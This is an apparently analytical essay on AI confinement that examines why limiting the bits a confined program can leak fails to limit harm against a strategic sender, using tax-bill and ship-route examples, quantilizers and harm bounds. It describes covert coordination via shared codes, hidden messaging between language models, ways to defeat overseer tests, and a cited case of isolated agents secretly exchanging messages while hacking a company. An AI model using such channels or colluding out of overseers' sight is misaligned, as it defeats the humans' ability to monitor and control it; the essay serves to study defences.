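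A program that doesn't reason might use those bits to leak the last digits of some fuel receipts. A strategic program could look for the short fact that would damage the company most, such as whether it will run out of cash next month. If the firm would also think of this fact first, the program and the firm don't have to discuss what the bills refer to. Game theorists call such an obvious common choice a Schelling point. With an equally obvious code, such as an odd amount for yes and an even one for no, the firm could learn the answer from a single bill. If the answer is yes, it could warn the company's lenders, who might then call in their loans.

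Cutting the number of plausible amounts from ten to two would reduce the capacity from 3.3 bits to 1 but leave this harm unchanged. Schroeder de Witt gives three conditions, any one of which lets a limit on leaked bits support a conclusion about harm:

- The sender is not strategic.
- The sender and receiver share too little knowledge to settle on a harmful fact.
- The remaining capacity is smaller than the entropy of the most harmful fact available to them.

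The entropy of a fact is the average number of bits needed to convey it. A yes-or-no fact with even odds has an entropy of 1 bit, and a more predictable one has less. If 1% of the firm's clients are about to run out of cash, the entropy is 0.08 bits, so the company would have to cut the capacity of a 10-bit bill by a factor of more than 120. Schroeder de Witt concludes that against a strategic sender, reducing the channel far enough amounts to removing it.

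The first condition is too weak, because even a tax program that can't reason might leak the worst fact if the firm kept the versions that sent the most useful bills. Thompson's genetic algorithm similarly kept circuits whose side effects helped.

The program and the firm share a codebook, which lets a short message mean a lot. Schroeder de Witt accepts that this is compression but thinks that description misses the problem. Lampson's approach already allows for any code, so a clever code doesn't break the limit on bits. But the limit doesn't determine which facts the code preserves, and a strategic sender preserves the ones that do the most damage.

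I would not call the divergence between leakage and harm new, and neither does he.

Moskowitz and Kang had warned about short, sensitive messages three decades earlier, and other researchers had long measured leaks by their value to an attacker. His contribution is to apply these ideas to confinement, where the sender can choose which fact to leak.

### What a limit on bits still guarantees

A limit on bits does restrict harm in one way. Mestel (2019), in *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems*, describes a result known as the "miracle" theorem. Score the receiver's success on a scale from 0 to 1, and let C be the capacity, measured by how much a single message can improve the receiver's best guess. Then

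expected gain with the leak ≤ 2^C × expected gain without it.

A related result extends the limit to any secret and any way of encoding it, so the limit holds even if the sender picks the worst fact to leak. *Compositional security and collateral leakage* (2016) adds that some secret always reaches the limit, so no smaller factor would be safe in general.

The theorem limits how many times larger a leak can make the receiver's gain, which is reassuring only if the receiver would have gained little without the leak. Suppose the tax program wants to reveal a four-digit code. The firm's chance of guessing it is 1 in 10,000, and three leaked bits raise the chance to at most 8 in 10,000. But if the secret is a yes-or-no fact with even odds, one leaked bit raises the firm's chance of being right from 50% to 100%. Schroeder de Witt's examples, such as whether someone will default on a loan, are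 mostly yes-or-no facts like this.

How capacity is measured also matters. Mutual information, the older measure, averages over many uses. Mestel gives the example of a system that reveals the whole secret one time in eight. The system looks fairly secure by this measure, because on average seven-eighths of the uncertainty remains.

### From leaked facts to steered choices

The concern is what the test routine can make the ship's planner do, since the planner has no secret to protect from it. We can still count bits, because Mestel shows that the capacity of a deterministic system is the logarithm of the number of different outputs the observer can see. For the planner, we hold x fixed, vary the subcomputation's behaviour s, and count the different routes d(x, s). If the subcomputation has C bits of influence, it can select among at most 2^C routes. With zero bits there is only one route,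 which is noninterference.

The harm depends on which routes the subcomputation can choose from and how it chooses among them. Suppose there are 1,024 routes, one of which leads onto a reef and causes a loss of 1,024, while the others cause no loss. The average loss across the routes is then 1.

| Bits | Routes within reach | Random selection from randomly drawn routes | Worst of randomly drawn routes | Worst route, if the reef is within reach |
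|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1,024 |
| 3 | 8 | 1 | 8 | 1,024 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1 | 1,024 | 1,024 |

Accidental leakage does about as much harm as the average available route, while an optimizer trying to cause serious damage can choose the most harmful one. This is the same difference between random and aimed influence as in the earlier example of 10,000 decisions, but here it arises within a single choice.

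Losses from accidental leaks are not always small, though. If the planner is undecided between a safe route and the reef, a leak that picks one at random loses 512 on average.

*Measuring Optimization Power* offers a way to check whether the last column gets too much from one bit. It measures an optimization process by how unlikely a random choice would be to do as well, and takes the logarithm to get bits. By this measure, finding the reef among 1,024 routes takes 10 bits. If the subcomputation supplies only one, the planner's own search can supply the other nine. Routes close to a reef may be short, so a planner looking for short routes could rank the reef route second without any help.

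Engineers could create the situation in the middle column on purpose. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) announced Taylor's work on quantilizers, agents that rank actions from some trusted distribution and pick at random from the top few percent. Taylor showed that picking from the top 10% has an expected cost at most 10 times that of picking from the whole distribution, because the restriction makes any single action at most 10 times as likely. For the top 1%, the expected cost is at most 100 times as high.

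The planner could use the same idea by drawing eight routes at random from those captains have sailed safely and letting a module choose one. The module would have 3 bits of influence and could raise the expected loss to at most eight times the average for such routes. This works only if the module can't predict or affect the draw. It also protects less well over many voyages. If one route in 1,024 leads onto the reef, a hostile module can choose such a route on about one voyage in 128, and has a 54% chance of wrecking a ship within 100 voyages. MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers also do badly in repeated games.

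### A planner that is not listening

Unlike the tax firm, the planner isn't looking for a message, so an optimizer in the test routine has to predict how the planner will respond to each delay. A small prediction error may make the optimizer's plan fail.

Suppose route 4,200 leads onto the reef, but a mistake on the chart makes it look like the best so far, and route 4,230 looks better still. To wreck the ship, the optimizer must make the planner stop after it examines route 4,200 and before it reaches route 4,230. The planner examines 100 routes a second, so this window lasts 0.3 seconds. If the planner's speed is equally likely to be anywhere within 1% of normal, the stopping point varies over about 84 routes, and the best-aimed delay succeeds 36% of the time. If the speed varies within 5%, it succeeds 7% of the time.

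This resembles Schroeder de Witt's second condition, except that the optimizer needs an accurate model of the planner instead of shared knowledge with a partner.

The weather model has an easier task, because the planner uses its output. An optimizer inside it wouldn't need the exact 30% threshold, because a forecast of 90% would keep the ship off the usual route under almost any sensible rule.

Some AI systems are willing receivers. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that in July 2026, supposedly isolated OpenAI agents exchanged messages on an unsanctioned board while hacking the AI company Hugging Face. These were whole agents that could write to and read from one another, not ignored modules of a larger agent.

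### Three guarantees

Engineers could try to guarantee noninterference, a limit on capacity or a limit on harm. For a harm bound H, the condition is

loss(d(x, s)) ≤ H for all x and s.

The subcomputation may then change the choice in any way, as long as every choice it can cause loses at most H. The planner could meet this condition by considering only routes that captains have checked and found to lose at most 5, but it would miss some better routes that nobody has checked.

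| Guarantee | Accidental leakage | Outer selection | Inner search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noninterference | Enough for the routes in the model | Not enough if trials can exploit effects outside the model | Not enough if the optimizer can find effects outside the model |
| Capacity bound | Usually enough if the stakes are spread out | Not enough alone | Not enough alone |
| Harm bound | Enough | Enough | Enough if the optimizer can't bypass or mislead the check |

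A proof of noninterference covers only a model of the machine, and it doesn't restrict what a stated output contains. An effect that the model omits, such as heat, will sometimes change the route by accident. These changes won't tend towards the worst route by themselves, but selection or an optimizer could make them do so.

A capacity bound is most useful against accidents, since fewer or rarer effects usually mean a smaller expected loss. A careless measurement of capacity can miss information that enters through outer selection, so an engineer has to count the behaviours of all the versions that selection could have produced. Suppose the company's monthly copying has produced a test routine that always takes exactly 20 seconds. An engineer who watches it every morning sees no variation and wrongly concludes that it sends zero bits. Each month, the company chose one of twenty versions,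 and that choice can put up to 4.3 bits of information about its voyages into the code, or up to 52 bits in a year.

A harm bound doesn't depend on where s came from, so unlike Arbital's conditions for preventing daemons, it doesn't require anyone to know whether an optimizer could arise. But someone has to be able to recognize harm, which is easier in a ship's route than in the code of Taylor's rocket robots. And the bound would fail if an optimizer in the subcomputation could alter the list of approved routes, so engineers still need something close to noninterference for the part of the system that does the checking.

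Losses also add up, so a limit of 5 per voyage allows a total loss of 1,000 over 200 voyages. An optimizer could cause the full 5 each time, while accidents would cause only the average loss. To limit total harm, engineers have to set a limit for the whole series of decisions.

### Whether capability favours the confined program

Schroeder de Witt argues that the problem he describes gets worse as AI systems become more capable. Planning, writing software and modelling other agents make these systems useful, but also help them build hidden channels and decide what to send. Overseers improve too, but he thinks their gains go mainly into monitoring, testing and reducing channel capacity, none of which necessarily limits harm. Agents that can authenticate their messages can also defeat a standard test in which an overseer poses as a collaborator to see whether a hidden channel exists.

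The evidence he cites makes parts of this plausible. Language models often settle on the same convention without communicating, and researchers have found simple forms of hidden messaging between them. But none of the secure schemes he reviews has a general guarantee against a monitor that alters messages instead of only reading them, and he reports that monitoring can substantially improve security. None of this evidence shows how the balance between hidden messaging and monitoring changes as both improve.

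The argument also leaves out other ways an overseer could use greater capability. A better planner could estimate the losses from each route more accurately and enforce a tighter bound on harm. A more capable customer might be able to recompute the tax bill, which would make Lampson's masking possible again. Schroeder de Witt recommends designing systems to limit harm and gives no reason why capable defenders couldn't get better at it.

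His claim is weaker still for an ignored subcomputation. Authentication and shared conventions help little without a willing receiver. A more capable optimizer would be better at predicting the planner, but only if it had information to work from. A more capable planner may also depend less on what the subcomputation does. A planner that examined 200 routes a second would finish its list of 6,000 in half a minute, so it would choose the same route whether the test took five seconds or twenty. If the company used the extra speed to lengthen the list to 12,000 routes, the test's running time could affect the choice again.
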